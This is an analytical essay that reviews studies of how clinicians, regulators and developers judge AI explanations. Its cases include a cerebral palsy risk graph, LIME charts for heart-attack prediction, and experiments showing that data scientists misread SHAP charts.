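The study lasted 18 months and covered nine infants, three clinicians and 73 hours of observation. To keep an experimental system from affecting care, the hospital let the team show clinicians a prediction only after the clinicians had decided on an infant's treatment. An early account of the work, *Clinicians don't know what explanations they need* (2025), describes how the design changed between two of the infants.

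At first the prototype showed only a number, with no explanation, because the team hoped the clinicians' questions would reveal what was missing. For one infant the number was 1%. A physiotherapist, whom the researchers call Siril, had seen slightly worrying signs together with two colleagues and planned to examine the child again in three months. She was uneasy that the result was so definite. Her caution was reasonable, because in the test by Groos and colleagues, 6 of the 117 infants the model had classed as healthy later developed cerebral palsy, although the rate may well be lower at scores as low as 1%.

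Siril asked whether she could see what the model had seen in the video. The developers concluded that she wanted to know where to look and did not necessarily need to know how the model reached its prediction. In the two weeks before the next examination, they built a graph showing the predicted risk in each five-second window along the video's timeline.

The next infant had a total risk of 8%, which matched the clinicians' own assessment. Siril and a colleague saw that the graph rose in the last 30 seconds, watched that part again, and pointed to a clenched fist and the position of a foot. Siril said she could now compare what she saw with what the model saw. The developers had feared that the clinicians would ask why the risk was high at that point, a question the developers could not have answered. To their surprise, the clinicians accepted the graph without an explanation. In other cases,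 clinicians who disagreed with the system worked out reasons for the disagreement themselves.

The developers later admitted that they had projected their own wishes onto the users. They wanted to know which patterns the model had found, partly because cerebral palsy has no known biological marker and the model might have discovered one. The developers in Zurich had a similar hope for their system.

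Clinicians accepted the graph, but they did not necessarily understand the model. None of the 19 points that the model tracks is on a finger. The nearest is the wrist, so the model could have detected a clenched fist only indirectly, if infants who clench their fists also move their wrists differently. Siril and her colleague had found a sign they considered meaningful in a part of the video where the model also gave a higher risk, and they could easily have assumed that the model had responded to the same sign. Sporsem and colleagues warn more generally that such a graph can create an illusion of understanding, so that clinicians treat the system almost as a colleague and give its output too much weight.

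The graph can also mislead about the total score. A three-minute video contains 36 five-second windows, only six of them in the last 30 seconds. If the application combined the windows by taking their median, as the published model does, those six could all have shown a risk of 100% and the total would still have fallen within the range of the other 30. The team had set out to mark which parts of the video determined the total, but the graph shows only where the risk was high.

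One of the rejected heat maps might have prevented the mistake about the fist, since it would have shown a stick figure without hands. Clinicians may need the graph for everyday work and the stick figure once, during their training, to learn what the model cannot detect. Nobody on the project seems to have tried using both.

It is also unknown whether the clinicians were right to trust the system. Sporsem and colleagues did not compare the predictions with later diagnoses, and nine infants would have been too few to tell. About nine in ten infants in the screening programme do not have cerebral palsy, so a group of nine would include about one who does. Because most infants do not have it, the clinicians and the model could also easily agree. If each independently judged 90% of infants to be healthy, they would still agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

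The researchers were also close to the project. Two of the paper's authors were among the people it studied, and the university, the hospital and one of these two authors may profit from sales of the system. Sporsem and colleagues disclose this, and the other two authors collected and analyzed the data. During the study, the researchers also gave the developers summaries of their observations in the clinic, which other teams might not have.

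The start-up has kept the graph. According to Norwegian SciTech News' *When a baby’s small movements have big consequences* (2026), its mock-up shows a risk for every five seconds, which a doctor can review alongside the video. But approval requires the company to explain how the AI reaches its decisions, so it still needs the kind of explanation that the clinicians managed without. The system had not been approved at the start of 2026. In October, Viseth reported in *Bruker KI for å avdekke cerebral parese hos babyer* (2026) that Lars Adde, the physiotherapist behind the system, hoped hospitals could begin using it in three to four years.

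### Evaluative AI

Sporsem and colleagues interpret their findings using an idea from Miller's *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). Miller describes two imaginary friends who help with difficult decisions. Bluster always gives an answer and then defends it. Prudence asks what you plan to do and gives you reasons for and against it. Most AI systems that explain their recommendations behave like Bluster, and Miller argues that this leads people to fixate on the recommendation or ignore it. He proposes systems that behave like Prudence, an approach he calls Evaluative AI.

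In Miller's example, a system helps a doctor to diagnose a patch of abnormal skin. It highlights three likely diagnoses out of seven possible ones, without choosing between them. The doctor selects one, basal cell carcinoma (a common skin cancer), and sees the evidence for and against it. The lesion's colour and occasional bleeding support the diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape and itchiness count against it. The doctor can then examine the other two in the same way before deciding. Miller bases this approach on research showing that experts tend to form a hypothesis quickly and then test it. In a study of trainee anaesthetists, those who looked for evidence against their first idea got the best results.

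The Norwegian application only partly fits this description. It let clinicians start from their own judgement and choose what to examine, as Miller recommends. But it gave a total risk, which is much closer to a recommendation than anything Prudence would offer. The graph broke that risk down into smaller predictions but gave no evidence for or against them, so the clinicians had to find the evidence themselves in the video. They had also made their decision before seeing the score, as the hospital required. Miller discusses withholding the AI's answer as a separate technique, called cognitive forcing, which can somewhat reduce over-reliance. Some of what Sporsem and colleagues credit to the graph may have come from the hospital's rule.

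Miller did not test his proposal in that paper. He reports that only three of more than 100 people at a talk preferred Bluster, but this only measures what the audience liked. He also concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing evidence takes more mental effort. Le, Miller and colleagues later tested a system of this kind in *Towards the New XAI* (2024). It led to more accurate decisions and less reliance on the AI than a system that made recommendations, but slightly increased under-reliance.

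Miller intends the approach for infrequent, important decisions that leave time to explore the options. Of the two hospitals, only the Norwegian clinic fits that description. About 30 infants a year enter its screening programme, and two specialists can rewatch half a minute of video, whereas a doctor in the Zurich unit may have minutes to decide on a scan. Even so, clinicians at both hospitals started from the model's output over time and checked it against something they could judge for themselves. The physician in Zurich picked out a day when the risk was high and wanted to compare it with what had happened to the patient. Siril did the same with the last 30 seconds of the video. Neither needed an explanation of how the model had produced its output.

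### Why asking the clinicians failed

The Norwegian team began by interviewing clinicians about the explanations they would need. The clinicians could not say, because they had no clear idea of what such a model was or what it could do, and had little to react to when they could only imagine one. The interviews did teach the developers something about the clinic and gave them several guesses to test.

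Tacit knowledge, which people can use but cannot fully put into words, made matters harder. One clinician described the assessment of an infant as holistic, a gut feeling that comes from observing the child. Clinicians who cannot list the signs behind their own judgement will struggle to specify which signs a computer should show them. They can still recognise a useful display when they see one, which may be why seeing a single number on a screen prompted the request when the interviews had not.

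A short course on machine learning might remedy the clinicians' unfamiliarity with AI, but it would not help with the problem of tacit knowledge. The study cannot show how much each problem contributed, because the clinicians were introduced to a working prototype and a real infant at the same time.

The clinicians in Zurich were much more articulate. They could name the scores they trusted and the facts they found missing, perhaps because doctors explicitly learn written severity scores for bleeding. But the most specific comments came from people who had the prototype in front of them. Earlier in the project, the clinicians had enthusiastically agreed with the developers that explanations were important, but the developers could not have told from this that the heat map would fail.

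Asking people directly works in some settings. Klünder (2025), in *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?*, compared 18 interviews, two focus groups and a survey with 188 usable responses at a German IT consulting company. The interviews, most of them well under half an hour long, yielded more distinct requests for explanations per hour than the other methods. But the software was a personnel management system that the company already used, and employees need no specialist intuition to say that they don't understand its behavior. Klünder also counted requests without testing whether people would use the resulting explanations, and mentions earlier research in which users tended to say yes when asked if they wanted an explanation, because they saw no disadvantage in having one.

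## Workshops and interviews with both groups

Comparing the two groups in a workshop takes less time than following a team for 18 months. The organisers show everyone the same display and ask for reactions, which gives clinicians more to respond to than the Norwegian team's first interviews did. The UK regulator's expert group used this method, and its clinicians struggled with LIME charts that the data scientists found simple.

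### Four workshops on heart-attack risk

Alattal and colleagues held four workshops on regulation, clinical use and data analysis. The data scientists used the records of 10,000 synthetic patients, which imitate real British general practice records and contain 22 variables, such as age, smoking and long-term illnesses. They trained three models the group had chosen and showed the group how well each performed.

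| Model | High-risk patients it caught | Low-risk patients it cleared | High-risk warnings that were right | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 78% | 85% | 46% | 0.90 |
| Random forest | 83% | 97% | 83% | 0.96 |
| Neural network | 75% | 85% | 43% | 0.80 |

The neural network came last or joint last on every measure, and more than half of its warnings were false alarms. The LIME charts explained this model because the data scientists treated it as the only one of the three that was a black box and needed extra tools. Clinicians who had seen these results had little reason to study the explanations closely. That may be partly why they were impatient with the charts, and they might have spent more time on them if the model had been better.

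The group also saw counterfactuals for the random forest. Each tree sorts patients by a series of questions, and a method called ExMatrix looks for the nearest path through the trees that would have led to the opposite prediction. The original display showed the paths for every tree. The group first thought it informative, then decided it was too complex for a clinic. A simplified version combined the trees and gave each input one bar, showing how far a change in that input would shift the prediction. Clinicians found this easier to read but said it would still take considerable time to use.

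The bars in the simplified version showed that a high-risk patient would have to become younger and no longer have angina or diabetes. Clinicians and data scientists agreed that this was poor advice, since nobody can change a patient's age or much of their medical history. Alattal and colleagues suggest DiCE, a method that lets designers forbid such changes. But the group also saw that the changes still allowed might not be enough to alter the prediction. In the logistic regression, a history of angina multiplied the odds of a heart attack by about 53, so there may be nothing some patients can do to bring their score down to low risk.

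### Regulators as a third audience

The regulators were much more interested in explanations of the whole model than of single predictions. They wanted to know which inputs mattered most overall, whether those inputs made clinical sense, and which patient groups the model served badly. They preferred a simple model to a neural network if it performed about as well. Their main concern about explanations of single predictions was whether clinicians could use them safely.

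This fits the argument about decisions. A regulator who approves a device affects every patient it is used on, so a fault in the model matters to her about as much as it does to a developer. She cannot repair the fault, as a developer can, but she can demand evidence or refuse approval. The clinicians asked for less. They wanted to know how well the model performed overall and that a regulator had approved it, and to have a short briefing before first use on the clinical considerations behind the model.

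The regulators noticed that the inputs ranked differently in the three models, and concluded that developers should compare several models before choosing one. The advice is sensible, but the rankings only weakly support it because the data scientists had used a different measure for each model. For the logistic regression they used odds ratios, which show how much the odds change with one unit of an input, so a disease that a patient either has or lacks can score far higher than one year of age. For the random forest they used a measure that tends to favour inputs with many possible values, and four of its top five were age, weight and two blood-pressure figures. For the neural network they shuffled each input's values among the patients and recorded how many more high-risk cases the model missed. Some of the differences in ranking may therefore have come from the measures rather than the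 models.

### Ten patients and eight clinicians

Alattal and colleagues then ran a pilot with eight practising clinicians from outside the expert group. The data scientists picked 50 synthetic patients, and the clinical team reduced them to ten, half of them high-risk. After a short briefing on how to read the explanations, the clinicians studied each patient's history, made a diagnosis and named the facts that had influenced them most. They then saw the network's prediction, its confidence and the explanation, and could change their minds.

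The table shows the diagnoses the clinicians made before they saw the network's output. A patient counted as high-risk if at least half of the clinicians said so.

| Number of patients | Risk in the data | Network's prediction | Clinicians' first diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | High | High | High |
| 1 | High | Low | High |
| 4 | Low | Low | High |
| 1 | Low | High | Low |

The clinicians disagreed with the network about six patients and switched to its answer for five of them. Four of the switches corrected a mistake, and the fifth replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one. The clinicians went from six correct diagnoses to nine, one more than the network achieved alone.

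The bad switch apparently concerned the high-risk patient whom the network had called low-risk. In the workshops, the group had singled out this kind of confident error as a serious safety concern. If the switch did concern this patient, all five switches went from high risk to low, and the clinicians held to their own judgment only when the network called a patient high-risk and they had not. The regulators saw the bad switch as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. But the clinicians had also called nine of the ten patients high-risk, so they may have been ready to believe they were being too cautious.

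It is less certain that the four corrections were improvements. The regulators pointed out that a record might end before a patient's heart attack, in which case the data would wrongly show a low risk. One of the four patients was 84 and had had a stroke, which five of the eight clinicians considered a significant risk factor. The network classified this patient as low-risk because they had no history of angina, atrial fibrillation or diabetes. The clinicians' change of mind counts as a correction, even though age and a previous stroke are recognised risk factors for heart disease.

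The choice of patients also makes it hard to judge how often it would be right to follow the network in practice. In the pilot, its high-risk warnings were right for four of five patients, and its low-risk predictions were also right four times out of five. In the full data, the high-risk warnings were right only 43% of the time, while the low-risk predictions were right about 96% of the time, judging by the network's other figures.

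All the clinicians said the explanations had raised their confidence in their diagnoses, particularly when the reasons matched their clinical knowledge. The study did not include a comparison in which clinicians saw the prediction without the explanation. The network's confidence scores were always very high or very low, and that alone could have persuaded clinicians to change their diagnoses.

Alattal and colleagues also report that the facts clinicians considered most important largely matched those most important to the network. For one high-risk patient, LIME ranked diabetes, angina and weight highest. Of the eight clinicians, five had named diabetes, six angina and two weight. But the researchers ran LIME ten times for each patient and counted any fact that reached the top three even once, which made agreement easier to find.

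### How much of the gap is training?

The pilot clinicians were satisfied with the same kind of output that the workshop clinicians had found confusing. Alattal and colleagues attribute the difference to the briefing. If they are right, part of the gap between developers and clinicians comes from a lack of practice, and a short lesson could reduce it.

However, the workshop clinicians had also had a tutorial, which covered explanations of single cases and of whole models. The organisers thought everyone in the group knew enough about machine learning to follow it. The pilot briefing may have worked better because it concentrated on reading the outputs, while the tutorial was a presentation to the whole group that also covered the models and their measures. Giving the briefing to a random half of the pilot clinicians would have shown whether it made a difference.

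The two groups also had different tasks. The workshop clinicians considered whether the charts would work in a busy clinic. The pilot clinicians saw the charts after reading the full history and committing to a diagnosis, so they could use the bars to check that diagnosis, much as the Norwegian physiotherapist used her graph. A doctor might find a chart clear in that setting but have no time for it on a ward. The pilot also did not test whether the clinicians understood the charts, for instance by asking them to predict how the score would change for a slightly different patient.

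Some clinicians do not want to read AI explanations at all, so training them to interpret LIME would not help, even if practice made reading faster. *Contrasting Attitudes Towards Current and Future AI Applications for Computerised Interpretation* (2024) reports interviews with clinicians about AI that reads ECGs, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Most did not particularly want to know how an algorithm reached its decision, as long as it was highly accurate. Some said that an emergency leaves no time to reason about a computer's output, and one who was already overwhelmed by information said, "I actually want to know less".

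### Two readings of the same Dutch interviews

Individual interviews avoid the pressure of a group. In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) analysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. They report that clinicians wanted to know how to act on an output, when it applied and how much weight to give it against their own judgement. The AI experts concentrated on performance figures and hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before training a model. Clinicians valued systems that gave them new information or reduced their uncertainty, whereas the AI experts prioritised high scores.

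*Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, 2026), an earlier analysis of the same 16 interviews, gives a different impression. It found four themes in both groups' answers. Clinicians should be able to tell whether their patient resembles the people in the training data, and they need performance figures that are meaningful in practice, specific warnings about misuse, and information that is easy to find and read. The two groups also criticised the AUC in similar ways. One AI expert said that developers try to maximise it although it describes the whole population. A clinician said that a model with an AUC of 0.88 is still not good if it strikes the wrong balance between missed cases and false alarms for the question at hand.

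The later analysis draws on standpoint theory, which holds that people's position in society shapes what they know. Researchers who start from this theory are more likely to notice differences between professions. They may be right, but the evidence about the experts is limited. Mingels and colleagues accompany this contrast with a quotation from an expert who worries that doctors understand the AUC only roughly and do not realise that a model can work better for some groups of patients than for others. The concern is about how clinicians use a figure, and the UK regulators had asked about the same problem.

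The interviewer also asked clinicians what information they would like to receive, but asked AI experts what information they thought they should provide. The experts never said what they needed for their own work, so the interviews mainly show how well they could guess what clinicians wanted. Judging by the shared themes, they guessed fairly well, at least on broad topics. Three of the experts worked on AI for medical imaging, three managed innovation and implementation, and two worked on data infrastructure, so some of them may never have built a model.

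Participants in these interviews compared three documents describing one model, rather than judging explanations of single predictions. The documents were a Model Card, a format intended for developers; Model Facts, a summary for clinicians inspired by the fact boxes that come with medicines; and TRIPOD-AI, a checklist for journal articles. Participants liked the first page of Model Facts best and the Model Card least. The reason is unclear because the documents differed in layout as well as content, and everyone saw them in the same order.

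Seeing the documents helped clinicians say what they wanted. At first they asked in general terms where the training data came from. When they read the TRIPOD-AI example, they realised they needed to know how many patients of each kind the data contained. The AI experts had raised this point before seeing the example. The bare number on a screen had a similar effect on the clinicians whom Sporsem and colleagues studied.

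AI experts and clinicians disagreed most clearly about who should enforce a model's limits. AI experts thought it safest for the software to block predictions for patients unlike those in the training data. Clinicians were divided, and some wanted to decide for themselves. They were also divided about pop-up warnings, and some expected their colleagues to tire of them and ignore them.

One clinician described entering an age of 70 for an unusually fit 80-year-old, to see how a more vital patient would respond to the treatment. The UK group had dismissed a change of age as useless advice because no patient can become younger, but this clinician used it to correct for fitness, which the model did not include. This is risky because the model predicts outcomes for 70-year-olds like those in its data, and a fit 80-year-old may not do as well. Blocking unsuitable ages would not prevent this if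 the model accepts 70. Adding a measure of fitness to the model would address the clinician's objection more safely, provided that the training data contained one.

Most of the Dutch clinicians said they could not check an AI system themselves and had to trust its developers, or the boards that review and approve such systems. One wanted testing in stages, as for new medicines. The UK clinicians' interest in regulatory approval suggests a similar division of labour, in which someone else studies the whole model so the doctor does not have to. This works only if regulators get the explanations they need, even when these would help little in a consultation.

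### Agreement in other studies

*A Proposed Participatory Framework for Explainable AI in mHealth* compared the views of users, developers, specialists in explainable AI and medical professionals on mobile health apps. All four groups thought that explanations mattered for trust. They differed on how to validate an app, what kind of explanation they preferred and who was responsible for it. The medical professionals wanted a short list of the most likely diagnoses, with links to guidelines and sources. As in Zurich, agreement that explanations matter is little evidence that a particular explanation will suit both domain experts and developers.

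Many of the developers interviewed for *Developer Insights into Designing AI-Based Computer Perception Tools* thought that an output should show which observations had played a significant role in it, partly so that clinicians could explain their recommendations to patients. A LIME chart does roughly this. The UK clinicians found it slow to use, but they had been thinking about making a diagnosis, and a chart too slow for that might still help in a later conversation with the patient.

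Developers and clinicians sometimes agree that explanations matter less than people suppose. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a review of interview studies and similar research, quotes a researcher who called clinicians "black boxes too" because they can hardly explain their own diagnoses. Some clinicians in the reviewed studies said much the same, as did one in the ECG interviews, who described relying partly on instinct after long experience.

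The review also found that people considered explanations especially important when the AI contradicted the clinician. The UK workshops used LIME on only two patients, one whom the network had classified correctly and one whom it had misclassified. The clinicians did not have to diagnose either patient first, so they may have judged the charts without the disagreement that would have made them more useful.

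### Consensus in small groups

In a workshop, people hear one another's opinions before settling their own. The UK expert group had 18 members, including five from the regulator and three from Brunel University, who ran the experiments. The paper's six authors all belonged to the group. The paper does not report how many clinicians found the LIME charts difficult, so the finding could reflect a general complaint or the views of one or two persuasive people.

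In Bienefeld and colleagues' survey of data scientists, one person's change of mind may have produced a consensus. After each round, the researchers sent participants the group's anonymous answers, and they stopped when agreement on every task had passed 70%. The share who thought that AI could monitor patients without human input was 63.6% in the first two rounds and 72.7% in the third. These figures correspond to seven and eight people out of 11, although 19 took part in the survey. If only 11 answered this question, one person switching was enough to pass 70%. Readers can see this shift because the researchers published the results of every round, whereas the UK paper describes only the views that emerged from the discussion.

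The clinicians in the UK workshops also knew that the people who had made the charts were in the group. That would normally make them more polite, so their criticism is more believable than praise would have been. The data scientists also reported the criticism even though it was unwelcome to them.

In the Dutch study, eight of the 11 invited AI experts agreed to an interview, but only eight of the 26 clinicians did. Eight of the clinicians who declined said they had no time, so the clinicians with the least time to read an explanation are the most likely to be missing from the interviews. Mingels works in a department that develops AI systems and already knew some of the participants, who were probably more interested in AI than most of their colleagues.

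## Studies of people trained in AI

Studies of people with technical training give little support to the idea that knowledge of AI is enough to make someone a good judge of explanations. Training helps people read explanations, but trained people also make some mistakes that others are less likely to make. Researchers therefore have little reason to treat developers' verdicts as correct and clinicians' disagreements as errors.

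### Three robots with the same moves

In *The Who in XAI* (2024), Ehsan, Passi and colleagues compared 96 students on a university AI course with 83 paid crowd workers who knew nothing about AI or programming. Participants imagined being stranded on another planet, where they relied on robots to fetch food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. They watched videos of three robots that made identical moves, succeeding in some videos and failing in others, and differed only in their explanations. In a scene where all three stood still among the boulders, one robot explained that it had to wait for a gap, another stated only its action ("I will stand still"), and the third displayed five unlabelled numbers.

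The numbers were Q-values. By trial and error, the robot had learned how much reward to expect from each action in each situation, and it always took the action with the highest value. The learning method, Q-learning, changes a value after each practice move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here Q(s, a) is the value of action a in situation s, r is the reward for that action, and max Q(s′, a′) is the best value available in the next situation. The factor γ makes later rewards count for less, and α sets how far the old value shifts towards the new estimate.

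In the boulder scene, the highest of the five numbers was about 2.07, so it must have been the value of standing still. The next highest was 1.33. Nobody told the participants that these were Q-values or which action each one belonged to, but a small minority of the students worked out that each number stood for an action and that the robot took the highest. Even they could not have learned from the numbers why standing still was best, because each update replaces the old value and the robot keeps no record of whether a low number came from a boulder one step away or from lava much further on.

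### How the two groups ranked the robots

Participants ranked the robots from first to third on five criteria: how understandable the explanations were, how confident they felt in the robot's ability, how intelligent it seemed, how friendly it seemed, and how willing they were to give it a second chance after it failed. The students ranked the robot that gave reasons significantly above both others on all five. The crowd workers ranked it significantly above the plain-statement robot only for friendliness.

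The table shows which of the other two robots each group preferred. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the group had no real preference. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

| Quality | AI students | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability | Plain statements (p = 0.002) | Plain statements (p < 0.001) |
| Confidence | No clear preference (p = 0.869) | Plain statements (p = 0.014) |
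| Intelligence | Numbers (p = 0.011) | No clear preference |
| Second chance | No clear preference (p = 0.902) | Plain statements (p = 0.003) |
| Friendliness | Plain statements (p < 0.001) | Plain statements (p < 0.001) |

The students found the numbers harder to understand than the plain statements, yet they thought the robot that displayed the numbers was more intelligent. Showing that their training had made them more easily impressed by numbers would require an interaction effect, meaning that the change of explanation mattered more to one group than to the other. A significant preference in one group and none in the other is not enough, because the two results may lie just on either side of the threshold for significance.

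Ehsan and colleagues found that, across all five qualities, the students' odds of ranking the numbers robot higher were 2.15 times those of the crowd workers, while the crowd workers' odds of ranking the plain-statement robot higher were about twice the students'. On intelligence alone, the groups did not differ significantly in how they ranked the numbers robot (p = 0.178), but the students ranked the plain-statement robot significantly lower (p = 0.031). The students' intelligence rankings may therefore reflect a low opinion of bare statements more than a high opinion of numbers.

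The groups' rankings of the numbers robot differed significantly for confidence, second chances and understandability. The gap was widest for understandability, and some of it was probably justified. The students had recently taken exams on reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning, so they had a better chance of making sense of the numbers.

### Misplaced faith in numbers

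Participants also explained their rankings. Many students associated mathematics with logic and intelligence. One did not understand the robot's method but could see that it was calculating something. Others could not yet interpret the numbers but expected to use them to find faults. "As an engineer, I want to fix things," one wrote. Some crowd workers, by contrast, trusted the numbers because they could not understand them at all, which they took as a sign of higher intelligence. Ehsan and colleagues conclude that both groups had unwarranted faith in numbers.

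This is a little unfair to the students. They were right that an algorithm had produced the numbers, which were the values the robot used to choose its moves. The reasons that both groups liked so much came from a separate program, trained on human explanations to produce plausible sentences. Of the three explanations, the numbers were the most faithful account of how the robot chose. With labels, they could also help an engineer see, for instance, that the robot had rated one other action nearly as highly as standing still.

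The students were wrong to treat the numbers as evidence of greater ability, because the same algorithm controlled all three robots. Participants did not know this, and the rules did not allow ties, so they could not rank the robots as equally intelligent. But if the students had believed the robots were equal, they would have ranked them more or less at random, and they did not.

The crowd workers made a different mistake with the plain statements. Several were reassured that the robot did what it said, and took this as a sign that it was working properly. But each action triggered a fixed phrase, so the words would have matched the actions however badly the robot was doing.

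The experiment is better evidence about training in AI than about developers or domain experts. Undergraduates stood in for developers and crowd workers for end users. No domain expert took part, so nobody could check the explanations against professional knowledge of lava fields, as the resident in Zurich could when objecting that no known link connected white blood cells with ischemia. The crowd workers also had no knowledge of programming, so the students' greater liking for numbers may have come from experience with code in general rather than from training in AI. Because participants only watched and ranked the robots, the study cannot show whether the students would have been better at repairing one.

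### Data scientists and planted faults

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested working data scientists on a task where some answers were clearly wrong. They gave 11 people at a large technology company a set of US census records from 1994, a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and a tool for explaining it. Five used SHAP, and the other six used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input, so people can read its behaviour from the curves.

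The researchers had altered the data to reproduce problems that data scientists face at work. For 10% of the high earners, they replaced the age with 38, the average in the data, as analysts sometimes do when values are missing. The model learned that people aged 38 were especially likely to earn a lot, and the charts showed a spike at that age.

Four of the 11 participants noticed something odd about age. Three noticed that two inputs both recorded education, three questioned the arbitrary grouping of working hours, and one noticed that the data listed the same kind of employer under three names. This made 11 detections out of a possible 44, although the researchers had asked about each affected input and counted any sign of doubt. Yet the participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation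 clearly shows it... makes sense."

Another participant ran a separate statistical test on age, found that it agreed with SHAP, and was satisfied. The test used the same altered data, so it could only confirm that the model had learned what the data contained. The chart was faithful to the model, and the participant read it correctly. But the participant did not ask whether earnings could really jump at 38 and fall again at 39, as an economist with no training in AI might well have done.

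Participants did much better on two broader questions. Ten doubted that a model trained on records from 1994 would work on current data, and eight recognised that explaining 20 wrong predictions was not enough to show how to improve the model. They were less sceptical when a chart seemed to offer an answer.

Kaur and colleagues surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the input names on the charts so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These respondents were less confident in the model than the others, but they were no less confident that the explanations were reasonable, and they considered the model about as ready for use. Only 5.6% of all respondents accurately described what the scores on a chart for a single prediction meant, and more than half did not understand them at all.

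These figures may make professionals look worse than they are. Anyone who rated their own experience with machine learning at 3 or more out of 7 could take part for a $20 gift card. The researchers discarded 56 of the 253 responses because the text was repeated or meaningless, and some of the remaining respondents may also have rushed. People who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model. They were also less confident that the model was reasonable, but the correlation was only −0.27, so experience accounted for about 7% of the variation in confidence.

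The choice of tool also mattered. Respondents read the additive model's curves more accurately than the SHAP charts and found them less tiring. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) tested another tool on ten practitioners. Most could use it to answer questions, but they struggled with background ideas such as how common each outcome was to begin with. The paper recommended good tutorials even for experienced practitioners. Kaur and colleagues had provided tutorials that covered the missing details, but many participants still misread the charts.

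### Who used explanations around 2019

Bhatt and colleagues found in their interviews that engineers were the most common readers of explanations. At one company, engineers used heat maps to check software that detected drivers' facial expressions. The heat maps showed that the detector for raised cheeks relied on the mouth, because people often raise their cheeks when they smile. The engineers had found a real fault, much as the students in the wolf experiment had noticed the snow. But they had no good way to combine heat maps from 100 million video frames, so they could study only a few cases at a time.

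Another organisation explained credit decisions for financial institutions. It found LIME's explanations counterintuitive, whereas risk analysts used Shapley values to check that a model relied on the same inputs as a person would. LIME can be unstable, so the organisation may have had good reason to distrust it. But if engineers choose the method that gives the most sensible-looking charts, they may miss the fault they are looking for.

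The same organisation converted Shapley values into percentages, in statements such as "55% of the decision was decided by your age". Percentages are easier to read but hide the size of the scores. For the invented patient, scores of 0.40 for the severity grade and 0.20 for the white-cell count would become 67% and 33%. If the same two factors had raised another patient's risk by only 0.04 and 0.02, the percentages would be identical, so a reader could mistake a trivial effect for a large one.

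### Developers' use of explanations now

Those interviews and the tests by Kaur and colleagues took place before language models came into wide use. More recently, in *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods in a recent project. Feature attribution was still the most common type of method, used by 24 respondents, who named 16 different versions of it. Machine-learning researchers and practitioners were still the most common intended readers, at 62%, but half of the respondents also had domain experts in mind.

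The most common reason for choosing a method was that it was easy to implement or well documented (53%), followed by its popularity (47%). Only 29% cited rigorous research. Similarly, the data scientist in the earlier study trusted SHAP because a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".

To check whether the explanations were correct, fifteen respondents compared them with expert knowledge, which tests only their plausibility, and twelve used a quantitative measure. Five did not check and assumed the explanations were correct because they matched their expectations, while three did not check and were unsure. Fifteen respondents said they had not known how to check the quality of an explanation. Yet 26 of the 34 said the method had helped them moderately or significantly, so at least seven must have found explanations helpful without knowing how to check their quality.

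Most of these respondents were academics, and only six worked in industry. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that people who liked explanations may have been more willing to answer. Nine others had used only models simple enough to read directly, and seven of them said this had helped significantly, compared with 15 of the 34. The group is tiny, but the result fits the earlier finding that people read additive models more accurately than SHAP charts.

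Outside research, some developers barely use explanation methods. For *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 engineers, data scientists and product staff at nine news organisations, including the BBC and Der Spiegel. Most of the organisations used software to recommend articles to individual readers, but none explicitly reported using explanation algorithms. When recommendations went wrong, engineers typically picked a few users and checked their reading histories by hand. One team rescaled its scores to run from 0 to 1 so that colleagues could tell high scores from low ones, which an engineer described as a type of explainability. Another engineer had tried debugging with a chatbot, but finding its mistakes took longer than finding the original problem probably would have.

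This seems to contradict the finding that engineers are the main users of explanations. However, Bhatt and colleagues mostly interviewed people from member organisations of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that studies good practice in the field, and these organisations were probably more interested in explanations than most. A poor news recommendation also does less harm than a wrong credit decision, so news engineers have less reason to investigate each one. It is also not certain that the news engineers lacked such tools, because one product manager thought that the engineers on the team "probably use everything".

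Training can also make people more critical of explanations. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) asked ten machine-learning experts and ten novices to use three kinds of explanation, including SHAP, in a no-code program. The novices rated the explanations more highly and tended to trust the system more readily, while the experts were more likely to find the details insufficient or incomplete. With only 20 participants, the difference in ratings fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.082). The result is consistent with the greater caution that Kaur and colleagues found among experienced users, but Abarca and colleagues did not test whether the experts' criticisms were correct.

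Developers increasingly have to judge explanations written by AI models, and many have little practice at it. For *ExCritique* (2026), researchers interviewed nine AI practitioners and academics about how they evaluate such explanations. Three had never had to evaluate one directly, so they drew on their experience of judging translations, summaries and similar work.

### Why developers are not a neutral standard

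If an evaluation of the income model had treated the 11 data scientists' answers as correct, a domain expert who questioned all four faults in the data would have been marked wrong in 33 of 44 comparisons with them. The data scientists knew more than she did about how the tools worked, but that knowledge did not help them judge whether the patterns in the charts made sense.

Treating domain experts as the standard causes the opposite problem, because developers would discard faithful explanations of a flawed model whenever experts found them implausible. Experts can also accept a wrong prediction that comes with an explanation. *Clinicians' Voice* (Röber, Goedhart and Birbil, 2024) cites two experiments in which explanations did not help people spot such errors.

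The news organisations that Kareem and colleagues interviewed used the knowledge of both editors and technical staff. At one, the software had linked a report of arson attacks at a synagogue to an article about Holocaust Memorial Day, and editors, who knew what the link would imply, warned the engineers that it might be inappropriate. At another, technical staff, who knew what readers had clicked on, showed editors which features the model relied on and explained why an article had attracted fewer young readers than the editors had expected.

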